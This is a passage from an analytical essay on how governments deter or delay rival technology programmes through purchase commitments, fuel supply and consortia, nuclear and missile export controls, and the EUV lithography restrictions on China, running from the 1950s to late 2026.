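to break even. Suppose D is €20 billion, c is €80 million and the whole market is 1,000 aircraft. Two manufacturers that sold 500 each would both need €120 million per aircraft. If the consortium's members commit themselves to 700, it needs only €109 million. A rival that won every one of the other 300 orders would still need €147 million.

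A promise to buy has this effect only if others believe it. The four Eurofighter countries planned to buy 620 aircraft but took only 472 before some placed new orders in the 2020s. The F-35 partners stated how many aircraft they expected to buy but kept the right to buy fewer. Work shares can make a promise more believable, as they did for Germany in the 1990s, because a government that cuts its order puts its own factories at risk. Exit charges also make a promise more believable, and they deter newcomers, as the penalty does in Aghion and Bolton's model.

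The strategy has an obvious weakness, since a government can always buy its own country's product. When the Rafale went on sale, the main European customers had already committed to the Eurofighter and others were joining the F-35. France ordered enough Rafales to keep the factory producing about 11 a year until exports arrived. The other countries' commitments made the Rafale more expensive for France but could not stop France from buying it. A country with a small air force, or one unwilling to pay extra for independence, would have found it much harder to continue.

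Germany's decision therefore matters to other countries too. Germany has about twice as many Eurofighters as Spain and would probably be the largest customer for an Airbus fighter. If it commits itself to GCAP, Spain and Sweden will have to find another large buyer, pay much more per aircraft or give up the project. If it stays out, GCAP will lack German money and may face a new European competitor in the early 2040s, when GCAP's aircraft should already have been on sale for several years.

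## Offering supply or partnership in return for restraint

A state may give up or postpone its own programme if other states sell it what the programme would have produced, teach it some of the technology or give it a share in a joint plant. Governments have made such offers most often in nuclear energy, because suppliers wanted to sell reactors without spreading nuclear weapons.

A state that gives up its own programme in return for supply becomes vulnerable, because once its engineers have dispersed, the supplier can threaten to stop and demand better terms. Sharing know-how reduces that risk but makes it easier for the state to build the technology itself, as in the bargain Stafford and Trager describe.

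### Why one plant can fuel reactors or bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that proportion. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, many research reactors use just under 20 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. Modern plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade. An operator who wants a higher concentration can feed the product through again.

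Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Making P kilograms of product and T of waste from F kilograms of feed takes

P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

units, where each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x)). If the waste contains 0.3 per cent, 25 kilograms at 90 per cent, a common yardstick for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units. A large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 units a year. A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year.

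Most of the work comes at the start, when the plant has to process a large amount of natural uranium to collect a little uranium-235:

| Enrichment reached (per cent) | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 66 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 60 | 98 |

The American think tank FDD (2026) cites the figure for 20 per cent to argue that Iran should have no enrichment at all. Davenport (2026) points out in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* that the remaining time also depends on the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. But suppliers face the same basic problem at every level of enrichment. They can sell reactor fuel fairly safely, whereas a country with its own enrichment plant has most of what it needs for a bomb.

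### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. Secrecy had already failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain from building bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the large store of fuel Eisenhower had described. Instead, the United States mostly dealt with countries directly. It signed agreements with dozens of governments, supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists. In return, the recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes.

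Recipients didn't promise to stay out of the sensitive parts of the technology. India got a research reactor from Canada and heavy water to run it from the United States. It promised to use both peacefully, but neither supplier required inspections. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and in May 1974 it set off a nuclear device that it called a peaceful explosive. In the earlier model's terms, the help had raised p, and India had faced little expected penalty for breaking its promise.

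The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, while the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and set no limit on enrichment. Nearly every country eventually joined, but many governments cared more about their neighbours being bound too than about access to technology, and some already had American protection.

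### Cheap American uranium

In the mid-1950s the six countries that were about to found Euratom considered building an enrichment plant together, and France was the keenest. The United States had almost all the enriched uranium in the West, and its weapons programme had already paid for the plants, so it could charge less than any new European plant. In 1956 it announced that it would release large quantities for use abroad and published low prices. Early in 1957 it assured Euratom's planners of a supply. The other five governments lost interest, and the six never built the plant.

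This is one of the better examples of supply preventing a rival programme. The Europeans had the industry to build a plant and were studying one, and the American price was a strong reason not to build it. The high cost of a plant would have discouraged some of them anyway, but without the American offer they would have had no obvious alternative source of fuel.

The offer didn't work on France, because American uranium came with a ban on military use and France wanted some for weapons. France built its own plant at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley, which began producing weapons-grade uranium in 1967, and tested a hydrogen bomb the following year. B (the value of access) was close to V (the value of having the capability) for a country that wanted only electricity, but it was much smaller than V for France, however cheap the fuel.

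American supply was also less dependable than the Europeans had hoped. In mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. Nobody meant this as a threat, but utilities planning reactors had to look elsewhere, and two European consortia were ready to take their orders.

### Urenco and the stolen designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s. They agreed to pool the work in the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and created Urenco the following year. The treaty barred the company from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Joint ownership also helped West Germany by making its enrichment work less alarming to its neighbours.

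Urenco absorbed three national programmes. Unlike a customer of the United States, each partner helped to govern the company and kept access to the technology, so none had much to gain from starting again alone. The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* calls it perhaps the most effective long-term consortium of its kind. But Urenco also competed successfully with the United States, where it now runs a plant whose centrifuge technology is closed to Americans.

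The partners protected their technology less well in the 1970s. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor on the project. He got access to secret centrifuge designs, partly by helping to translate German documents, and learned which companies made the components. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led the construction of an enrichment plant there. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan also passed centrifuge designs to Iran and Libya.

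Khan's theft shows how an outsider can benefit when a consortium spreads its secrets over several countries and their subcontractors. Klaus Fuchs had exposed the same weakness in the Manhattan Project. Pakistan had never been a partner in Urenco, so the theft doesn't show that partners turn into rivals. It might also have happened without the consortium, since the Dutch had been developing centrifuges before Urenco existed and a purely national project might have employed the same careless subcontractor.

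### Eurodif and Iran's missing fuel

France organised Eurodif in the early 1970s with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The partners paid for a large enrichment plant in France and were entitled to a share of its output, but France kept the technology. This arrangement was safer than Urenco's in one respect, because investors learned little that would help them build a plant, but it left them entirely dependent on France.

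Belgium, Italy and Spain never built enrichment plants of their own. They were on good terms with France and could also buy fuel elsewhere. Iran also joined Eurodif, taking over Sweden's 10 per cent share in the mid-1970s and lending the consortium $1 billion and then another $180 million. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped paying, but later demanded the uranium. According to the Washington Institute, Iran never received its share of the uranium, and the dispute over its money lasted until 1991.

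Iranian officials say that France withheld the uranium under American pressure, and that Iran can therefore never again rely on foreign suppliers alone. That account is too one-sided, given Iran's own cancellations. But a government deciding whether to build its own programme has to judge what it can expect from future suppliers, and the Eurodif dispute gave Iran a strong argument for expecting little.

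Iran drew a similar lesson from a research reactor in Tehran. The United States supplied the reactor, which started up in 1967 on weapons-grade fuel. Argentina later converted it to use fuel enriched to 20 per cent. When that fuel was running out in 2009, France, Russia and the United States offered to arrange replacement fuel if Iran first sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad. Iran wanted a simultaneous exchange because it feared giving up the uranium and getting nothing in return. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent itself.

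A fuel bank keeps a reserve outside any one supplier's control to make supply more reliable. The American investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, contributed $50 million to one the IAEA runs in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large power reactor. A country can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons, provided the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about the country's nuclear activities.

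That condition is sensible, but it excludes the countries most likely to fear a cut-off. Iran has been in dispute with the IAEA for much of the past two decades, so the bank would have been of little use to it. Iran has contracts with Russia to fuel its power station at Bushehr, but still says it needs its own enrichment as a backup. The Washington Institute thinks the Iranian government also wants to preserve the option of making weapons. Both motives could be real, and better fuel guarantees would address only the need for a backup.

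### A regional consortium for Iran

In a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment, including a cap of 3.67 per cent, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although Iran was complying. By 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures that Davenport quotes. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

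A month earlier, negotiators had turned to a joint enrichment plant. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a plan on 11 May for a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But Dawn reported that Iran's foreign ministry denied proposing the idea, and Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) traces it to Oman. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written version on 31 May.

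Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) describes a proposed consortium whose members might include the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and Turkey. It would sell fuel to countries with civil nuclear programmes, under IAEA inspection. For an agreed period, Iran would enrich uranium to only 3 per cent and shut its underground plants. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reports that the United States would also help Iran get new power reactors. Once Iran began to benefit from these promises, it would have to stop enriching on its own soil.

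The proposal left open where the consortium's plant would be, but the United States wanted it outside Iran. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium outside Iran was "certainly doomed to fail", but that one inside the country might be worth considering. Sinaiee (2025) reports in *Island vibes?* that on 4 June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled out any halt to enrichment in Iran.

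The dispute over where to put the plant was about who could break the deal. The other members could cut off Iran's supply if the plant were abroad, as Iran believed France had done, while the Iranian government could seize a plant on its own soil. Foreign staff and inspectors would make a seizure easier to notice, but the Washington Institute warns that they could also become hostages. It considers a consortium a way to save face, and advises American officials to judge any plant in Iran as if the government might one day take it over.

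The argument for a plant inside Iran is that it would let Iran's neighbours see and partly control its nuclear work. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy, also argued that regional partners would give Iran some protection against attack. Iran might then have less reason to want a bomb. That protection depends on the partners being willing to stay and able to restrain the United States and Israel, which is a lot to ask of Gulf states with little need for the fuel.

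Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites later that month. When talks resumed in February 2026, Iran offered to stop enriching uranium for several years, then enrich to up to 20 per cent to fuel planned research reactors, without stockpiling enriched gas. Witkoff offered free reactor fuel for life if Iran gave up enrichment entirely. Iran refused and, by Witkoff's account, called the offer an assault on its dignity. He concluded that Iran only wanted to enrich.

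Davenport thinks Witkoff should have expected a refusal. The United States had left the 2015 agreement and then joined in bombing Iran during negotiations. Supplying American fuel would also have required a formal agreement that Congress could block. Refusal of free fuel is evidence of a wish for weapons only if the recipient believes the supply would continue, so this refusal was very weak evidence. On 28 February, two days after the last meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei.

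The later talks focused on how long Iran would stop enriching and what would happen to its stockpile. In April the United States asked for a 20-year halt and Iran offered fewer than ten, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). In May Trump said 20 years would be enough if Iran guaranteed it properly, but *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026) reports that Iran still rejected a halt of that length. WPLG's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft memorandum in June that would have required Iran to dilute its enriched uranium and would have suspended American sanctions without ending them.

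Arab News' *Trump says he wants ‘real deal’ with Iran* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed about the stockpile in November, when Araghchi insisted that it stay in Iran. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed on 5 December that the United States accept civilian enrichment in Iran if Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reports that the United States was still resisting any deal that did not end Iranian enrichment, and that Iran's parliament was considering a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The regional consortium was still only a proposal.

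In July 2026 the United States announced an agreement to help Saudi Arabia, one of the suggested partners, start a civil nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). Al Bawaba's *Uranium enrichment deal for Saudi awaiting Trump signature* (2026) claims that the draft would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. If that is right, a Saudi government with its own enrichment plant would have less reason to share one with Iran, and Iran would find it harder to accept stricter terms than Saudi Arabia's.

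### Diverting effort from weapons

A partnership can also use resources that a country might otherwise spend on weapons, without requiring the country to promise anything. American officials backed the rocket consortium ELDO in 1966 partly for this reason.

France was the main target. Its new missiles burned solid fuel, so they could stay loaded for years and be fired at short notice. Liquid hydrogen is excellent for the upper stages of space rockets but a poor missile fuel, because it has to be kept extremely cold. American officials reasoned that if France worked on hydrogen stages, it would have fewer resources for its nuclear force.

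France took part in ELDO while continuing its own missile programme. It built the second stage of ELDO's rocket and got the consortium to move its launches to French Guiana. Meanwhile, its defence ministry had the first land-based missiles ready in 1971, and a French submarine with nuclear missiles began its first patrol in early 1972. ELDO probably took some money that the French military wanted, since the military reportedly hoped ELDO would collapse. But President de Gaulle gave the nuclear force priority, so a space project was unlikely to deprive it of funds. France later used its work on hydrogen in Ariane's third stage, so the supposedly harmless alternative helped create a commercial rival.

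The Multilateral Force was a more direct attempt to satisfy allies that wanted nuclear weapons. Under the plan American officials promoted from 1963, NATO countries would jointly own 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew from several countries. West Germany would take part in nuclear defence without having a bomb of its own, but the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

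In December 1962 President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines and offered them to France on similar terms. In January 1963 de Gaulle turned down both the missiles and the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear force shared among NATO members. France did not yet have suitable submarines or warheads, and it wanted a force that no ally could veto. De Gaulle thought most of the value of a nuclear force lay in national control, which a shared force could not provide.

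The British case shows that a weapon supplied by an ally can replace a national one. In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile and arranged to buy an American one, Skybolt. The United States then cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results, which caused a political crisis in London and led to the sale of Polaris missiles to Britain. Britain accepted relying on American missiles partly because it kept what it valued most in the programme, its own warheads and the ability to use the missiles alone in an extreme emergency.

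West Germany supported the Multilateral Force, but Britain disliked it and the Soviet Union opposed any German role in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964, and NATO instead set up a nuclear planning committee for its members. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The Multilateral Force was never created, so it cannot explain German restraint, though the long negotiations may have helped to keep the question of Germany's nuclear role within the alliance.

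### What the statistical studies found

Several political scientists have tested whether civil nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann compared countries year by year, controlling for factors such as industrial capacity and military disputes. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats.

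About four-fifths of the countries that started a nuclear weapons programme had received civil nuclear help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before such help was available. From 1955 to 2000, no country started a programme without it. These figures alone exaggerate the danger of civil help, because most countries that received it never started a weapons programme. Such programmes are also so rare that doubling the risk would still leave it low. For example, if 3 countries in 1,000 would start one in a given year without civil help, 6 in 1,000 would start one with it.

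Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looks at a much narrower kind of help: weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Little more than a dozen such transfers took place between 1951 and 2000. Countries that received them were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as China, Israel and Pakistan did, though Japan and Brazil did not. With so few cases, judging one or two of them differently could change the estimated effect considerably.

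Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) compared the IAEA's own aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to handling used fuel, with its aid in fields such as medicine and farming. Countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but the other aid had no such association. IAEA inspectors are meant to prevent that pursuit. The finding supports the idea that the kind of aid matters more than whether a country receives any.

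The main difficulty with these studies is deciding whether the help or the ambition to build a bomb came first. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors and training. Christoph Bluth, Kroenig and two other critics challenged Fuhrmann on this and other grounds in *International Security* in 2010. Kroenig also argued that sensitive technology was the dangerous element and that ordinary civil cooperation was much less important.

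Fuhrmann replied that his original article had tested for this by estimating two equations together, one for the number of agreements and one for weapons programmes, and that civil help still had an effect. He also drew on the history of India and South Africa, where scientists who had benefited from foreign help later made a bomb easier to build and to argue for. The equations weaken the objection but can't rule it out, because they require a factor that affects civil agreements without affecting the wish for weapons, which is hard to find. Kroenig's narrower result is easier to believe, since an enrichment plant directly removes one of the main obstacles to a bomb.

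Civil nuclear help may also restrain a country by giving it more to lose. In the mid-1970s the United States warned South Korea that buying a French plant to extract plutonium would endanger American support, including loans for its power reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Congress extended such threats to other countries in 1976 and 1977 with laws that cut off American aid to those that traded in enrichment or plutonium technology without adequate safeguards. In a study of sanctions, Miller concludes that the threat created by these laws deterred countries that depended on the United States, but not insulated ones such as Libya and North Korea.

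In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes gained technical ability but were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that a power programme attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and makes sanctions more damaging, since reactors need fuel and parts. Fuhrmann counted all civil agreements and Miller counted power programmes, so both results can be right. Training and research reactors may help a country towards a bomb, while a large power industry that buys its fuel abroad leaves the country more exposed to sanctions if it tries to build one.

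## Export controls shared by supplier countries

A country with a large nuclear power industry has reason to fear a cut-off by one supplier only if its other suppliers would also refuse to sell. The United States could restrict satellite launches on its own, under its directive NSAM 338, because no other country could offer a suitable launch in time. Most technologies are made in several countries, so those countries' governments have to agree on what not to sell.

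### How a shared list works

The governments draw up a common list of goods, software and know-how, with technical limits that officials can check, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the range of a rocket. Each government then writes the list into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government, which considers the buyer, the stated use and the risk of resale. In most groups the other members cannot overrule that decision. Members often tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned down in Italy doesn't place the order in Germany.

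An export control agreement gets weaker as more countries make the item. Suppose each of them keeps it from a determined buyer 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The buyer succeeds 5 per cent of the time if there is one maker, but has about a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of getting the item from at least one of seven. If one of the seven stays outside the group and sells freely, the other six can at most force the buyer to pay more or accept a worse product. Buyers can also order something just below the technical limit, or look for used equipment.

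### CoCom, the nuclear suppliers and the missile regime

The United States and its European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, and any of them could veto another's request for an exception.

Computers give a rough measure of the controls' effect. IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964. Soviet-bloc engineers copied it and began producing their versions around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. CoCom caused only part of that eight-year lag, because Soviet factories also had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives.

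CoCom's members did not always stop their own companies from breaking the export rules. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, after describing them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. A Norwegian arms maker supplied the controllers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

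The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in 1975, after India's nuclear test, and now has 48 members. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless those countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. India refused, and its own mines could not supply enough uranium. By 2008–09 its power reactors were running at only about half their capacity. The group exempted India in September 2008, and with imported fuel the reactors reached about 80 per cent of capacity within four years. Meanwhile, India had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and was building an arsenal. The controls hurt the civil industry much more than the weapons programme because India's reactors needed hundreds of tonnes of uranium a year, while a bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium.

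The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments announced in 1987, had a clearer success. Its members agreed to be very reluctant to export rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, or their main parts. Argentina was then working with Egypt and Iraq on the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. A network of West German and Italian companies supplied much of the technology. The supplier governments pressured these companies, and in 1988 the United States arrested an engineer who was smuggling rocket materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew the following year, and Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991. Argentina later gave up the remaining parts and joined the regime.

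The Condor II never reached even "built but marginal" on the outcome scale. The regime was partly responsible, because Argentina depended on foreign parts. But Argentina was also in a severe economic crisis, and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with Washington. North Korea, which stayed outside the regime, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and other countries throughout the same period.

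### Stopping a programme or delaying it

Export controls delay programmes more often than they end them. In 1991 India arranged to buy hydrogen-burning rocket engines from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make more. The United States imposed sanctions under its missile rules, although it had once encouraged Europe to work on hydrogen. Russia then supplied the engines without the technology. India developed its own engine and first flew it successfully in January 2014. If India could otherwise have been making the Soviet engine under licence by about 2000, the loss of the technology transfer delayed it by more than a decade but left it with an independent engine industry.

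The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970, and about 17 if they began later. Export controls became much stricter over the same period, but Hymans blames the slowdown mainly on bad management by the governments that wanted the bomb.

Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is also sceptical about controls. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and countries' own engineering has improved since then. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. According to MIT News, Kemp concludes that today's policies would not have stopped those earlier programmes. Libya, a partial exception, ordered parts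 for thousands of centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network but never got a plant running, so some countries lack even these minimal resources.

Kemp's argument depends on old designs remaining good enough. A 1960s centrifuge design can still make material for a bomb, but a chipmaking machine from that decade would be useless to a modern chipmaker. Controls should therefore stay effective for longer when a technology's leaders keep improving it. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which has only one supplier, is the best current test of this.

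### Why chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet light

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting light from a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

d = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good factories. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines put a thin layer of water above the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, and use light of 193 nanometres. That gives a line about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of 0.33 the line is only about 12 nanometres wide.

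Chipmakers can get finer patterns from DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slow and causes more defects. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the EUV machines, estimated that a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

Producing the EUV light is the hardest part. Lasers create it by striking 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly flawless mirrors.

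### EUV LLC and the choice of a Dutch partner

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986, but his audience hardly believed them. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and the US government's weapons laboratories developed the idea further. When the US Energy Department stopped funding the work in the mid-1990s, the chipmaker Intel paid to keep the researchers together.

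In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy through a joint company, EUV LLC. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) report in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* that the companies promised $250 million to three national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. In return the companies got the rights to the inventions, though the government could use them for defence free of charge. Unlike a consortium such as CERN, EUV LLC had companies rather than governments as members, but its dependence on government laboratories gave the US government a say over its partners.

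The chipmakers wanted the best toolmaker to turn the research into a machine and were negotiating a licence with Nikon. Nikon had 50 per cent of the world market for the main type of lithography machine, Canon 29 per cent and ASML 10 per cent. The American makers together had less than 10 per cent. Critics said that Nikon could use technology from American laboratories to drive the remaining American competitors out of the market. Supporters answered that the chipmakers were paying for the research and were entitled to choose their suppliers.

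The agreement required a "net U.S. benefit", and the government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to the Japanese companies. VerWey attributes this to political pressure over taxpayers' money rather than a plan to protect a strategic technology.

Intel then pushed for ASML to join, and some American officials objected to that too. ASML joined in 1999 and in return promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 per cent of the components of its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what it learned in EUCLIDES, its European research programme. ASML's *Making EUV* describes this as EUCLIDES and the Americans joining forces, while Japan pursued its own programme.

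The rule on American components mattered most, though nobody had designed it to control exports. According to VerWey, it ensured that the machines would contain enough American technology to fall under American export controls.

### How ASML became the only supplier

Nikon and Canon pursued EUV even though they were kept out of EUV LLC. Japan set up a government-funded programme in 1998, and by 2002 it reported an early prototype. Both companies promised customers EUV machines. But Canon had spent years on X-rays, and Nikon worked on electron beams until 2005, so they had divided their efforts while ASML concentrated on EUV. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

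A former head of EUV LLC thought that the refusal to license the Japanese companies had prevented real competition. They did lose access to the best-funded research while EUV was becoming practical, although Japanese and American researchers began to exchange results more closely in 2001. The rising cost probably did more to leave only one supplier, because few companies could keep paying for development before they had anything to sell. In 2001 toolmakers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, and by 2010 ASML's first preproduction model cost $120 million.

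ASML could continue developing EUV because its customers helped to pay for it. In 2012 Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC $1 billion each, to buy shares in ASML and fund further EUV research. ASML had bought SVG, the last American maker of lithography machines, in 2001, and it now bought Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

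The Japanese programme counts as "built but marginal" because it produced prototypes but no commercial machine. The American government had wanted to save its toolmakers from Nikon, but it ended up with no American toolmaker and a Dutch monopoly that relied on American parts.

### The controls on China

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. ASML needed a Dutch licence to deliver the first one, and in 2019 the government let the existing licence lapse. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

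This was an informal arrangement between two governments. CoCom had closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, which can block additions to the common list. In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted exports of chipmaking equipment more broadly. It then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to introduce similar rules, and in 2023 the Dutch government limited exports of some of ASML's DUV machines.

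The later limits left a large gap. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its chipmakers can still buy one older model of ASML's immersion machines, which use the layer of water. With repeated exposures, the chipmakers can use these machines to make 7-nanometre chips. TSMC started producing that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips.

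Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) explains that the bill would ban sales of immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies and stop ASML from servicing the ones they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt the same rules. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

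Dutch firms have much to lose, though less than before. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 14 per cent, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

### China's own machines

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), the machine filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

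The project relies heavily on people and parts from abroad. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, reverse-engineered the company's machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. The builders salvage parts from older ASML machines and buy others second-hand through intermediaries. Reuters' sources say the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

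The prototype had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its greatest weakness is the optics, because the builders cannot obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The light is also too weak. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Another team converts 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light and would need about 5.5 per cent for commercial use.

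In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate light source that it says is 90 per cent Chinese-made. Its output is 15 watts, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade foreign governments that the controls are pointless.

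China is further ahead with DUV. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that merged two earlier teams, has delivered its first five immersion machines to chip factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company plans about 20 more in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 in a typical year. A closely related Chinese machine resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical parts of the new machines still come from Japan, and late deliveries have held back production.

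Forecasts of when China will catch up differ partly because they refer to different milestones:

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the project, quoted by Reuters | No forecast | Working chips by 2030 (official goal 2028) |
| The analyst Dylan Patel, cited by Low and colleagues | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| The bank UBS, cited by TrendForce | High-volume production in 2028–31 | Unlikely before 2036 |
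| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s |

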